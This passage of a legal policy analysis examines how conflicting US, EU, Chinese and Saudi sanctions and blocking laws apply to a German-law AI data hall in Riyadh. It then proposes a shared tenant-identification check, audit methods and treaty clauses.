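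Blocking laws create a different conflict, because they forbid companies to comply with another state's sanctions. Under such a law, an operator may not turn a tenant away for being on the foreign list, but it may do so for an unrelated reason, such as unpaid bills.

### The EU blocking statute and Bank Melli

The EU adopted its blocking statute in 1996 in response to American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. Its annex lists the foreign laws covered. Al-Haq's *Defending Justice* (2025), a legal brief by a Palestinian human-rights group, explains that EU persons may not comply with those laws, directly or indirectly, and that the statute applies in every member state without further legislation. A company must tell the European Commission within 30 days if a listed law affects its interests. It can sue to recover losses caused by the foreign sanctions and ask the Commission for permission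 to comply if not complying would seriously damage its interests or the EU's.

In the main case, the telephone company Telekom Deutschland supplied the lines that the Hamburg branch of Bank Melli Iran needed to do business. In 2018, after the United States put the bank back on the Treasury list, Telekom ended all its contracts with the bank early. It gave no reasons and had no authorisation from the Commission, according to Elvinger Hoss' *Foreign sanctions*. Telekom's parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States, so it had a lot to lose there. The bank argued that the termination notices broke the blocking statute and were therefore void under the German Civil Code, as Linklaters explains.

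A Hamburg court first ordered Telekom to keep the lines working until the normal notice period ended. Telekom then gave ordinary notice, which the court accepted, and the bank appealed. The appeal court doubted that the statute treated companies fairly. According to Lupicinio's *Judgment of the Court of Justice on Case C-124/20*, the appeal court thought the Commission granted authorisations sparingly and that a risk of economic loss alone was not enough to get one. It asked the EU's Court of Justice how to apply the statute.

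In December 2021 the CJEU held that the statute applies even if no American official has given the company instructions. A company may still end a contract without giving reasons if national law allows it. But if the evidence suggests at first sight that the company was complying with an American law in the annex, it has to prove that it was not. If it fails, a court may annul the termination, provided that the company's likely losses would not be disproportionate when weighed against the statute's aims. In weighing them, the court may take into account that the company never asked the Commission for authorisation.

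Steptoe warns that EU companies may now have to defend ordinary business decisions in court. An operator with a genuine commercial reason for dropping a listed tenant should therefore record it at the time. Under the proportionality test, companies with a large American business have the best chance of escaping annulment because they can show the greatest potential loss. This is awkward because they are also the companies most likely to follow American sanctions.

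The blocking statute binds companies incorporated in the EU, including the German subsidiary of an American group, but not an American company acting through a branch. Setting up a German subsidiary to run the Riyadh hall would therefore bring the operator under the statute, even though the hall is outside Europe.

### China's blocking rules

China's Ministry of Commerce issued blocking rules in January 2021 that let it prohibit compliance with specific foreign measures. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, passed that June, forbids any organisation or individual from implementing or helping to implement discriminatory foreign restrictions against Chinese citizens and organisations. It also lets the victims sue in Chinese courts.

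The ministry first used the 2021 rules on 2 May 2026. Its order prohibited anyone in China from applying the US Treasury's listing of five small Chinese oil refineries, according to Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China’s Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026*. A month earlier the State Council, China's cabinet, had issued two wider regulations. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) finds few new legal concepts in them but says they organise and selectively expand the tools China has built since 2020. Those tools now include court orders against enforcing foreign measures and a "malicious entity list", according to China Justice Observer's *China Promulgates Regulations to Systematize Framework Against Foreign Extraterritorial Overreach* (2026).

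China's new regulations could affect an operator in Riyadh even if it never checks a sanctions list. Debevoise's *China’s New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) includes export controls among the foreign measures that China can now counteract. An operator that turns away a subsidiary of a Shanghai company because of the American chip rule could therefore face a claim in a Chinese court. Morrison Foerster notes that the second regulation limits information gathering on Chinese supply chains. The chip rule requires an operator to look for Chinese owners, so the operator might get into trouble for asking a Chinese group about its companies and customers, even before turning anyone away.

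How much a Chinese judgment matters depends on what the operator has in China. A company with no staff, sales or assets there can probably ignore one, but an American cloud company with a large Chinese business cannot, nor can a Chinese company running the data hall.

### American antiboycott rules in Saudi Arabia

The United States has a blocking law of its own, aimed mainly at the Arab League's boycott of Israel. Commerce Department rules forbid American companies to support a foreign boycott that the US government does not approve. The rules also apply to foreign companies that American companies control, in much of their business with the United States. Companies covered by the rules may not agree to refuse Israeli customers at a boycotting country's request, or answer questions about their dealings with Israel that are asked as part of the boycott. They must also report such requests.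 Separate Treasury rules take away some tax benefits from companies that take part in a boycott.

In 1994 Saudi Arabia and the other Gulf monarchies announced that they would stop boycotting foreign companies for trading with Israel, but Saudi Arabia did not end its own boycott of Israel. The US Treasury still lists it among eight countries that "require or may require" cooperation with a boycott, and KPMG (2026) reports that the list of 18 May made no changes. An American company with a data hall in Riyadh must therefore report its Saudi operations on its tax return. The listing does not show that Saudi officials have made boycott demands of any cloud company.

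The most likely problem is a screening form in which a Saudi partner asks the American operator to certify that no tenant in the hall is Israeli. The operator would have to decline and report the request to the Commerce Department. A subtler problem could arise in a virtual hub, where each foreign state needs Saudi approval. If Saudi Arabia approved many states but not Israel, and allowed only customers from approved states, an American provider might in effect have agreed to exclude Israeli companies. Whether that broke American law would depend on why Israel was not among the approved states and what the provider had signed. The law has an exception for residents of a boycotting country who follow local law in business done exclusively inside it, but renting servers to customers around the world would probably not qualify.

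### What to do when a name matches

Suppose the screening software finds the name of the Malaysian firm's founder on a list. The operator should then take these steps, completing the first two within hours if the tenant is already using the service:

1. **Confirm the identity.** Compare the founder's date of birth, nationality and passport number with the entry. The US Treasury's entries often give all of these. A provider that had collected only the minimum data under the 2024 proposal would have to ask the founder for them first.
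2. **Determine whose prohibition binds this operator.** Ask whether the list restricts dealing or supply, and whether it covers the company, the staff handling the account or the chips. The operator should also check for a blocking law at this point, since even a temporary suspension can count as complying with the foreign list.
3. **Suspend or refuse.** If a dealing ban applies, turn down a new applicant. For an existing tenant, stop the service and freeze any prepaid money, but keep the data until a lawyer has decided whether the tenant may have it back.
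4. **Seek a licence.** Apply to the authority whose rule is in the way, and do not assume that one licence is enough.
5. **Report.** American companies must tell the Treasury about blocked property and rejected transactions within ten business days. EU sanctions on Russia require a report to the national authority within two weeks.
6. **Limit what the operator discloses.** Give the tenant and other authorities only what the law allows or requires.

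Licences need particular care because they may lift only some restrictions. *General License No. 62*, issued in August 2026 by the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), allows certain preparations for telecoms investments in Venezuela, but a note adds that companies must still follow the Commerce Department's export rules. National authorities also have less freedom with UN listings. The 2025 *General Licence* from OFSI, Britain's financial-sanctions office, lets lawyers take payment from people on most of the UK's own sanctions lists. According to Mondaq, it does not cover people whom Britain listed to meet UN obligations.

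Poor reporting can be expensive even when the underlying business was small. In October 2026 the freight company Pegasus Worldwide Logistics agreed to pay OFAC $175,015. Four of the ten apparent violations involved importing a machine from a listed supplier. The other six involved reporting rules, and Pegasus had failed for six months to answer a Treasury subpoena fully.

Under a blocking law, a letter telling the tenant that it is on the American list is honest but also strong evidence of a breach. Even if the operator says nothing, a court may presume from the timing, after Bank Melli, that it acted because of the list. The operator should take legal advice before sending the letter and should not invent a commercial excuse.

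### A tenant listed only by the United States

On 9 October 2026 the United States put the International Criminal Court (ICC) on the Treasury list. It had already listed the court's prosecutor and several judges over the court's investigations of Americans and Israelis. American companies and individuals must now block any of the court's property they hold and report it to OFAC, according to *October 9, 2026* (2026), a post on the compliance blog Mr. Sanctions. The court is an unlikely customer for a data hall in Saudi Arabia, which never joined it, but it is a useful test case because the EU supports it while the United States sanctions it.

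Suppose the court stores its files in the Riyadh hall, with Germany as the guest state, and an American company runs the hall through a branch. The company must stop the service unless a licence allows it. The Treasury issued four general licences with the listing. One covers "Certain Transactions Related to Telecommunications and Enterprise Software", according to OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* (2026). Rented servers are neither telephone lines nor software, so the operator would have to check whether the licence covers them and perhaps apply for its own. Anadolu Ajansı's *AB'nin UCM'yi ABD yaptırımlarından koruyacak "Engelleme Tüzüğü"ne ilişkin belirsizlik sürüyor* reports that one of the temporary exemptions ends on 7 April 2027.

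The EU has not yet created a conflict with the American order on the International Criminal Court (ICC), because its blocking statute covers only the foreign laws listed in its annex, and the order is not among them. On 4 December the EU's justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, still would not say whether the Commission would add it. EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (2026) reports that Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign-policy chief, calls the statute a last resort.

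If the Commission does add the order, the result will depend on how the American company has organised its business in Riyadh.

| Operator | Now | If the EU adds the order to the annex |
|---|---|---|
| American company's branch | Must stop anything no licence covers | The same, unless the treaty applies the blocking statute to every operator in the hall |
| Its German subsidiary | May serve the court without American staff or support, but risks American sanctions | May not drop the court because of the American order, unless the Commission authorises it |
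| Its Saudi subsidiary | May serve the court without American staff or support, but risks American sanctions | The same, unless the treaty applies the blocking statute to every operator in the hall |

The two subsidiaries have less freedom in practice than in law. They would probably run the American parent's software and need its engineers when something broke, and those engineers may not help a listed customer. Companies outside the United States also risk being listed themselves. The Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) names technology companies among those at risk.

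This threat led at least one cloud company to stop serving the court before the listing. ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts in September, according to CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026). Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026) reports that the court was also preparing for more sanctions and had stopped using Microsoft's software.

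European lawyers disagree about whether the blocking statute would help. Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, urges the Commission to act before the American licence expires. The Commission last updated the annex in 2018, and the new version took effect in August, two months after the June decision. At that pace, the Commission would have to decide by early February 2027. The sanctions researcher James Patrick Sexton is sceptical and predicts, in the Asser Institute's *US sanctions against the ICC* (2026), that most companies would rather pay an EU fine than risk losing access to the American financial system. That seems right for banks and for any operator that depends on American chips. In Germany the maximum fine is €500,000, which is small compared with the value of a large American business. The statute could still help a company that wants to keep serving the court, because the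 company could tell its shareholders and lenders that EU law forbids it to leave.

The ICC case would leave the American branch without a lawful choice only if the EU extended the annex and the treaty extended the statute to the branch. A Cuban tenant would create the same conflict today for the German subsidiary. American sanctions on Cuba bind foreign companies that Americans own or control, and have been in the annex since 1996. The subsidiary therefore breaks American law if it rents servers to a Cuban state company and EU law if it refuses because of the embargo, unless Washington permits the rental or Brussels permits the refusal.

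In 2007 the Austrian bank BAWAG closed the accounts of about 100 Cubans before an American fund took over the bank. Austria opened proceedings under the blocking statute, but dropped the case after the United States granted a licence and the bank reopened the accounts.

Sanctions lists conflict over Iran less often now than they did in 2018. The UN's sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025 and the EU restored many of its own, so fewer Iranian tenants are listed only by the United States.

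### A tenant listed by the guest state but not by the host

Suppose the EU lists a company in Kazakhstan for shipping electronics to the Russian army, but Saudi Arabia and the United States do not. If the treaty makes the EU list binding in the hall, the operator must turn the company away. Saudi law does not appear to require the operator to accept it, so refusal complies with the law in all three jurisdictions. If the treaty does not extend the EU list to the hall, the American branch may be free to accept the company, which would embarrass Germany because the hall is supposed to be under German law.

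The case is harder if the company was already a tenant when the EU listed it. If it had paid $2 million in advance, EU law would forbid the operator to refund the money, because that would make funds available to a listed company. The tenant could sue in Riyadh, where a judge might treat it as an unlisted customer that had paid for a service and not received it. EU sanctions regulations protect companies that freeze money in good faith, but a Saudi court might apply that protection only if the treaty or the contract required it to. If the court ordered a refund, the operator would have to break either EU law or the court's order. It might avoid this by asking a German authority and the Saudi court to let it pay the money into a frozen account.

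The conflict would rarely arise in a virtual hub, because German law would not cover a Kazakh company's files there.

### What the states could agree in advance

The treaty between Saudi Arabia and Germany, together with the operator's own agreement with the Saudi authority, could settle most of the disputes between those two states. It should:

- name the lists that apply in the hall, and state whether they bind every operator there or only German and Saudi ones
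- say whether the EU blocking statute applies to operators it would not normally cover
- protect an operator from lawsuits in both countries if it freezes an account in good faith under a named list
- provide an account for frozen prepayments, and a period in which a newly listed tenant can retrieve its data if the UN's rules allow it
- name one office in each government that answers questions about matches within a few days

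Applying the blocking statute to every operator is probably a mistake. The American branch would be unable to obey both the statute and American law, and Germany would gain little power over it because its head office and most of its money are in the United States. Germany could better protect an important customer by choosing an operator with no American parent, although the American chips would remain a weakness.

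Neither the treaty nor the operator's agreement can exempt an American company from the Treasury's sanctions list or a company with Chinese business from China's blocking rules. Before the hall opens, Saudi Arabia and Germany could ask Washington for a general licence that at least covers returning data to tenants the United States later lists. The Treasury can withdraw the licence at any time, so the operator should also keep each tenant's files in a form the tenant can quickly move elsewhere.

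## Replacing duplicate checks with one that several authorities accept

The operator outside Riyadh may one day have to identify the Malaysian firm three times, under American, German and Saudi rules. The three governments still have time to agree on one check before each writes its own, because the 2024 American proposal is not final and no known German or Saudi rule requires a full check of cloud customers.

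Separate checks could also give different answers. The founder's brother owns exactly 25 per cent of the firm. The 2024 proposal counts owners with 25 per cent or more, so he belongs in the American file. German money-laundering law, a likely model for a German cloud rule, counts only stakes above 25 per cent, so the German file would omit him. (An EU regulation changes the test to 25 per cent or more in July 2027.) A Saudi rule might require a certified Arabic translation of the register extract. The operator might keep the American file in Virginia for two years after the account closes and the German one in the hall for five. If the founder later sells her shares and the staff correct only two of the three files, an investigator who compares them can't tell whether the mismatch is fraud or a clerical error.

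### What duplication would cost

In its impact analysis for the 2024 proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security priced each part of a customer identification program. It valued an operations manager's time at $118 an hour and a lawyer's at $157, double the average wages to cover benefits and overheads. The table applies its figures to a hall that signs up 1,000 tenants in its first year, the analysis's upper estimate for new accounts at one company. It assumes that:

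- all the tenants are foreign, and the hall has no resellers or AI training to report
- a German and a Saudi program would each cost as much as the American one, with no shared work
- the operator updates each program once and certifies it once, at the analysis's lower cost estimates
- with a shared check, the operator still studies three sets of rules and certifies to three authorities, and for each additional authority it spends a quarter of the original checking time on extra questions (the quarter is a guess)

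| First-year cost | One program | Two separate programs | Three separate programs | One shared check, three authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the rules | $1,806 | $3,612 | $5,418 | $5,418 |
| Writing the program | $9,440 | $18,880 | $28,320 | $9,440 |
| Checking 1,000 tenants | $38,940 | $77,880 | $116,820 | $58,410 |
| Updating | $4,872 | $9,744 | $14,616 | $4,872 |
| Certifying | $1,729 | $3,458 | $5,187 | $5,187 |
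| Total | $56,787 | $113,574 | $170,361 | $83,327 |

Three separate programs cost about $170 per tenant, and the shared check costs about $83. The difference is trivial for a tenant that rents hundreds of AI chips. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, 400 H100s cost $1.7 million for 90 days, about ten thousand times as much as the three separate programs. Sharing saves more per tenant in a small hall, where fewer tenants split the fixed costs. With 100 tenants, three programs would cost $652 per tenant and a shared check $308.

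These figures are probably too low, because they are based on only 20 minutes per check and include only staff time, even though the analysis lists a secure record-keeping system among the tasks. If a check cost $500, the low end of the range for banks, three programs for 1,000 tenants would cost $1.55 million, and sharing checks would save about $780,000. These amounts exclude the tenant's own time and the cost of waiting for approval.

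### Four ways to organise the check

The states could put one of themselves in charge or agree to accept the same check.

| Design | Who holds the files | Who can act on them | Where gaps open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guest state leads | The operator, with access for the guest state | The guest state, with little power over a foreign operator | Neighbouring halls may have different standards |
| Home state supervises its operators everywhere | The operator and its parent | The home state, mainly through fines on the parent | Some operators come from states with no such rule |
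| Host state clears each tenant | The host's authority | The host state, by refusing or expelling the tenant | Owners change after clearance, and resellers bring in uncleared customers |
| One check by reliance | The operator, with access for each authority | Each state, under its own law | One mistake misleads every authority |

Germany has the best claim to lead if the hall exists to give tenants German law. It would already guarantee the operator's conduct in an extended hub, and its identification rule could apply there alongside EU data-protection law. But a Saudi campus might contain halls for five guest states, and a tenant that failed the German check could apply to another hall. A guest state could set a low standard to attract business, since other governments would blame Saudi Arabia for any attacks launched from the campus.

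An American company would probably prefer home-state supervision, because it could run one program in every country where it operates. The United States could also enforce its rules without entering the hall. But competitors from other countries would follow different rules or none, and the 2024 proposal would leave out many American-owned subsidiaries. German tenants who chose the hall to stay out of American reach would dislike having copies of their passports kept at an American head office.

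Clearance by the host government would cover every operator in Saudi Arabia. If the register of hubs that O'Connell describes also listed tenants, the competent authority could spot a tenant that split a large order among unconnected operators. One objection is that customers come to a zone partly to keep their affairs away from the host government. Saudi officials could also use clearance to exclude dissidents or Israeli companies. Excluding Israeli companies could bring an American operator into conflict with the antiboycott rules.

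Under reliance, the operator would have to check each tenant once, to a standard all three states had accepted. The check would establish facts, such as who owns the tenant and where its parent company has its headquarters. Each state would still apply its own sanctions lists and licence rules to those facts.

Duplicate checks would catch some mistakes, but fewer than independent checks would, because all three would use the same register extract and the same passports. Three independent checks that each caught half of all front companies would together catch seven in eight. Repetition also hurts honest tenants. If each independent check wrongly rejected 2 per cent of them, the three would turn away almost 6 per cent. The $87 per tenant that sharing saves in the example would pay for another 44 minutes of an operations manager's time, and one longer investigation would probably find more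 than repeating a short one twice would.

The designs can also be combined. The operator could run a shared identity check while the Saudi authority received only each large tenant's name, ultimate parent and total processing performance. That would let the authority detect split orders without receiving every customer's passport.

### Reliance between banks

Banks have dealt with duplicate checks for decades. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets the standards against money laundering that most countries follow. Its rule on reliance, as given in CFATF's *Recommendation 17* (CFATF is its Caribbean counterpart), lets countries allow a bank to use another institution's work in identifying a customer, finding its beneficial owners and establishing the purpose of the account. The bank must:

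- obtain the necessary information immediately
- make sure that it can get copies of the documents on request without delay
- satisfy itself that the other institution has proper procedures and that an authority supervises it

Countries must also consider the risk in the places where these institutions are based. The bank that relies on the check remains responsible for it and must do its own monitoring once the account is open.

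Reliance differs from outsourcing, in which a checker follows the bank's procedures under the bank's control. In reliance, the other institution usually already serves the customer and follows its own procedures. Under the Task Force's rule, one company accepts another's check, whereas in the hall three authorities would accept one operator's check. The rule's conditions still suit this arrangement, because each authority would need the basic facts at once, the documents on request, and a reason to trust the operator.

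Supervision is the hardest condition to meet. CFATF's text limits reliance to supervised financial institutions and certain other businesses and professions, including lawyers and accountants. Nobody seems to supervise how cloud companies in Riyadh identify their customers, so the US and German governments would have little to rely on until an authority did.

The operator might instead use a check by the Malaysian firm's bank, which should already know who owns the firm. The bank would need the firm's consent to share its file, and would probably not know who would use the chips. Still, the bank's confirmation of the ownership chart would be stronger evidence than another copy of the firm's own documents.

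The 2024 proposal would let a company that only resells American services adopt its American supplier's identification program by agreement. This would save most of the $9,440 cost of writing its own, but the reseller would still have to check its own customers. American bank rules go further and let a bank rely on another regulated institution's check if doing so is reasonable and the other institution certifies its program every year. The Commerce Department could add a similar clause to a final rule.

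### Banks' foreign branches

The Task Force also has a rule for banks abroad, Recommendation 18. If the host country's standards are weaker, a bank's branches and majority-owned subsidiaries must apply the home country's standards as far as local law allows. If local law prevents them from fully doing so, the bank must take extra precautions and tell its home supervisor, who may eventually ask it to leave the host country. The 2024 proposal, by contrast, does not treat foreign subsidiaries as US providers.

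The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, made up of bank supervisors from the main financial centres, gives similar advice in *Sound management of risks related to money laundering and financing of terrorism* (2014). A local office should follow the higher standard where home and host countries' requirements differ, according to the passage reproduced by Better Regulation, a compliance-information service. Local rules should not impair a banking group's ability to obtain and review information.

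The higher-standard rule would settle many differences in the Riyadh hall. The operator would record anyone who owns 25 per cent or more of a customer, which satisfies both the American and the German tests, and keep files for the longer period. But the rule could not settle a dispute in which one state required a passport copy and another considered it excessive.

Cross-border supervision failed badly at Danske Bank's Estonian branch, where about €200 billion passed through non-resident customers' accounts between 2007 and 2015. The bank's own investigation found much of it suspicious. The branch had its own computer system and kept many documents in Estonian or Russian, so head office in Copenhagen saw little of what was happening. When the scandal broke, the Danish and Estonian supervisors disagreed publicly about which of them should have stopped it. An operator's head office and all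 the authorities must therefore be able to read the files, and the agreement should specify which authority must act first.

### FATCA and reporting through the local government

The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), a 2010 American law, required banks around the world to find and report American account holders. Banks that refused could lose 30 per cent of certain payments from the United States. Privacy or banking law in many countries prevented banks from complying, so the US Treasury negotiated agreements with those countries' governments. According to the IRS's *FATCA information for governments*, these agreements remove legal obstacles in the partner country and reduce the burden on its banks.

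Under Model 1 agreements, banks report to their own tax authority, which passes the information to the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Some versions also provide for the US to send information in return. Under Model 2, banks report directly to the IRS. Clearstream, a securities-settlement company, says Model 2 was a response to possible conflicts with national law and has no reciprocal version.

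By February 2016 the US Treasury had signed agreements, or settled their substance, with more than 100 countries, according to The Tax Adviser. Banks that ignored the American reporting requirement then risked breaking their own country's law, which the local government could enforce on its own territory.

Germany and Saudi Arabia both have Model 1 FATCA agreements with the United States. An agreement on computing power could work the same way: the operator would report its large tenants and their ultimate parents to the Saudi authority, which would pass the information to the US government. Saudi law would then permit the disclosure, and no American official would need to enter the data hall. FATCA agreements also let banks use their existing anti-money-laundering checks to identify who controls a company, so one check already serves two governments.

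The United States had strong leverage over the banks because they needed access to American payments, and operators similarly need American chips. But FATCA mostly concerns America's own taxpayers, whereas the operator would be reporting on Malaysians, Germans and others over whom Washington has a weaker claim. Some European banks closed Americans' accounts to avoid the compliance work, and operators might likewise drop tenants from countries that require more investigation.

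Poor data was another weakness. In 2019 the US Government Accountability Office found that the IRS had trouble matching banks' reports with tax returns, because many taxpayer numbers were missing or wrong. The 2024 proposal requires no national identity numbers, so authorities comparing tenant files could have the same trouble. For companies, the shared check should include the company registration number, which is usually public.

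### Which records can leave the hall

The GDPR protects information about people, not companies. The Malaysian firm's registration number and the headquarters of its ultimate parent are normally not personal data, but its founder's passport is. The GDPR therefore does little to prevent most of what an authority needs for chip control from going to another government. The operator should keep the company's details separate from the personal documents so that it can send one without the other.

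The GDPR could apply in the hall even if the operator had no business in Europe. Article 3(3) extends it to places where a member state's law applies under public international law, such as embassies. A hall governed by German law under a treaty would arguably qualify. Sending the founder's passport to a Saudi office across the street would then count as a transfer to a country outside the EU and need a legal ground.

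A treaty between Germany and Saudi Arabia could provide that ground, and could also serve as the international agreement that Article 48 requires for foreign disclosure orders. The GDPR lets member states make such treaties if the treaties protect people's rights and leave EU data law intact. A German-Saudi treaty would not help with an American order. Germany's mutual legal assistance treaty with the United States, in force since 2009, covers criminal investigations but not routine audits of a cloud company.

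Even a signed agreement may conflict with data-protection law. Belgium's data-protection authority ruled in 2023 that sending bank data to the United States under FATCA broke the GDPR. A court annulled the decision, but the authority reached a similar conclusion in 2025. Older agreements like Belgium's have some protection because the GDPR preserves lawful ones signed before 24 May 2016. A new hub treaty would lack that protection, so it should state which data the authorities may exchange, for what purpose and for how long.

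Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law covers the handling of personal data in the kingdom, so it probably applies to the account file unless the hub law displaces it. Article 29 allows transfers abroad for purposes that include carrying out an agreement to which the kingdom is a party. The hub treaty could therefore authorise a transfer to Berlin, and a separate agreement with the United States could authorise one to Washington. The law generally limits transfers to the minimum data needed and forbids those that would harm the kingdom's security or vital interests.

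The hall's immunities could be a bigger obstacle. According to Al Tamimi & Company, Saudi officials may enter a private hub only in an emergency, and the provisions on private hubs also apply to extended hubs unless the parties agree otherwise. CMS finds the draft less clear on whether extended hubs get the same privileges. If they do, an operator could keep its customer files from Saudi inspectors by storing them on a server in the hall. Storing them elsewhere might not solve the problem, because the Vienna Convention protects an embassy's archives wherever they are, and a hub treaty might copy that wording. The treaty should expressly exclude the operator's customer files from the immunity.

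American investigators could reach the same files through the company. US law lets them obtain basic subscriber records with a subpoena, without a judge's approval. These records include the customer's name and address, connection times, and the "means and source of payment", a phrase that also appears in the 2024 proposal. The proposal would therefore require providers to collect and verify much of the information that American investigators can most easily demand.

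The CLOUD Act applies these powers to records that a provider controls abroad. It lets the provider object that an order conflicts with the law of certain partner countries, but only if the order concerns the contents of communications. If the order is for a subscriber's identity file, the provider would have to argue more generally that the court should respect foreign law.

Following the bank supervisors' advice about sharing files with head office therefore carries a legal risk. If the American parent can open the Saudi subsidiary's customer files at any time, a US court is more likely to find that the parent controls those files. Germany could ask the subsidiary to give its parent only statistics and company details, but the parent might then miss a failing check, as Danske's head office did.

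### Auditing a hall that inspectors cannot enter

Saudi inspectors can enter a virtual hub unless the approval says otherwise, because the draft gives such hubs no immunity. In an extended hub, their access depends on the treaty, and American officials would probably need permission from both Germany and Saudi Arabia.

An audit of customer checks mostly requires documents. Under the 2024 proposal, the Commerce Department could judge a provider from its certification forms, its correspondence, public sources and anything else the Department had obtained. It could recommend improvements or review the provider's transactions under its separate powers over the security of the technology supply chain. The Department also asked whether it should require internal or outside audits.

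Officials reviewing forms would have time to read a provider's program but not to investigate many of its customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected to review 500 notifications, with two officials each spending an average of ten hours on every one. At its stated rate of $102.30 an hour, that would cost about $1 million, but the bureau gives the total as $409,200, which would pay for only four hours per official on each notification.

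To prove that a check took place, the operator's record should show who made it and when, which documents they saw, and which version of each sanctions list they searched. It should also contain an extract obtained directly from the register, the calculation of the tenant's computing power, and the reason for accepting or refusing the tenant. Otherwise an operator could fabricate a convincing record shortly before an audit.

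A digital fingerprint would make backdating harder. The operator would run each finished file through a hash function, which produces a short code that changes if anybody alters the file, and send the code to the authorities the same day. They cannot read the file from the code, but an auditor can later recalculate the code and confirm that nobody has changed the file since. The code does not show that the documents in the file were genuine.

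Auditors can then examine a random sample of files. If 50 of 1,000 files are defective, a sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. If only 10 tenants are front companies, the chance of including one falls to about 46 per cent, and the auditor might not recognise it. Random sampling is good for finding a careless operator but not a rare, well-disguised tenant. Auditors should also check the largest rentals and the files with warning signs. They should also send the operator a few false applications, which doesn't require entering the hall.

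If the host or guest state blocks an inspection, the United States can put pressure on the operator. Under a policy of October 2022, if a government prevents American officers from checking goods exported to a company, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List after 60 days, which makes deliveries to it harder. After another 60 days, BIS can move it to the Entity List. If Saudi Arabia or Germany refused to let American officers count the chips in the hall, the operator could face serious restrictions within about four months.

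Similar pressure worked in a dispute over company audits. China had long kept American inspectors from examining the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress threatened to bar the companies from American stock exchanges if this continued. China agreed to inspections in Hong Kong in 2022, and that December the American audit regulator announced it had full access for the first time. The threat was credible because the companies wanted American investors. Washington has comparable power over the operator because it needs new chips.

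The 2026 chip rule adds penalties for people and companies as well as for countries that tolerate evasion. BIS may put foreign persons involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily prohibit exports to them. These measures are easier to target than import restrictions on a whole country, which would also punish Saudi businesses unconnected to the hall.

Saudi Arabia's strongest penalty is to terminate the hub, which would punish every tenant for the operator's failure. A careless identity check might not be sufficient grounds for termination. Termination would also be slow, because virtual hubs have a 120-day transition, which Reed Smith describes as a maximum and Pinsent Masons as a minimum. A tenant could complete a three-month training run in that time.

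The competent authority therefore needs milder penalties that take effect sooner. For example, it could stop the operator from accepting new tenants until an auditor confirms that the operator is checking them properly. Existing tenants could continue working, and the operator would have a strong reason to fix the problem quickly.

### Clauses for the agreement

A treaty between Saudi Arabia and Germany can make those two states accept one check, but it cannot bind the United States. Washington would have to recognise the check separately, perhaps in its final identification rule or in the conditions of a chip licence. The treaty's clauses should be ones that it could also accept:

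1. **Coverage.** The check applies to every operator in the hall, including subsidiaries and resellers, wherever their sales staff work.
2. **Common standard.** An annex lists the facts and documents required, including each company's registration number, its beneficial owners from 25 per cent, and its ultimate parent with the parent's headquarters. A joint committee updates the annex when either state changes its law.
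3. **Recognition.** A check that meets the annex satisfies both states' identification rules. Each state keeps its own sanctions lists and its right to refuse a tenant, subject to what the treaty says about conflicting lists.
4. **Responsibility.** The operator remains liable for a bad check even if a reseller or bank did part of the work. One named authority must investigate first when something goes wrong.
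5. **Records.** The operator keeps each file for the longest period either state requires, and a named custodian takes over the files if the hub closes.
6. **Access.** Both authorities can see company details at any time. They can obtain personal documents for a stated investigation within ten days. The hall's immunity does not cover these files.
7. **Demands from other states.** The operator tells both authorities about a foreign demand for a file unless the law forbids it. The treaty names the office that handles such requests and the legal ground for any transfer.
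8. **Large rentals.** Operators report each large tenant's total computing power and ultimate parent to the Saudi authority, which adds up rentals across halls and warns both states about split orders.
9. **Audit.** A joint team may enter the places where the operator keeps its files and chips, choose its own sample and send test applications. It may not open tenants' data.
10. **Penalties.** The operator has 30 days to correct a serious fault. If it fails, it may not accept new tenants, and after a further period the states can replace it. Termination of the hub is the last resort.
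11. **Withdrawal of recognition.** Either state may stop accepting new checks at 30 days' notice if audits show that they are unreliable. Existing tenants keep their accounts while the operator checks them again, starting with the largest.
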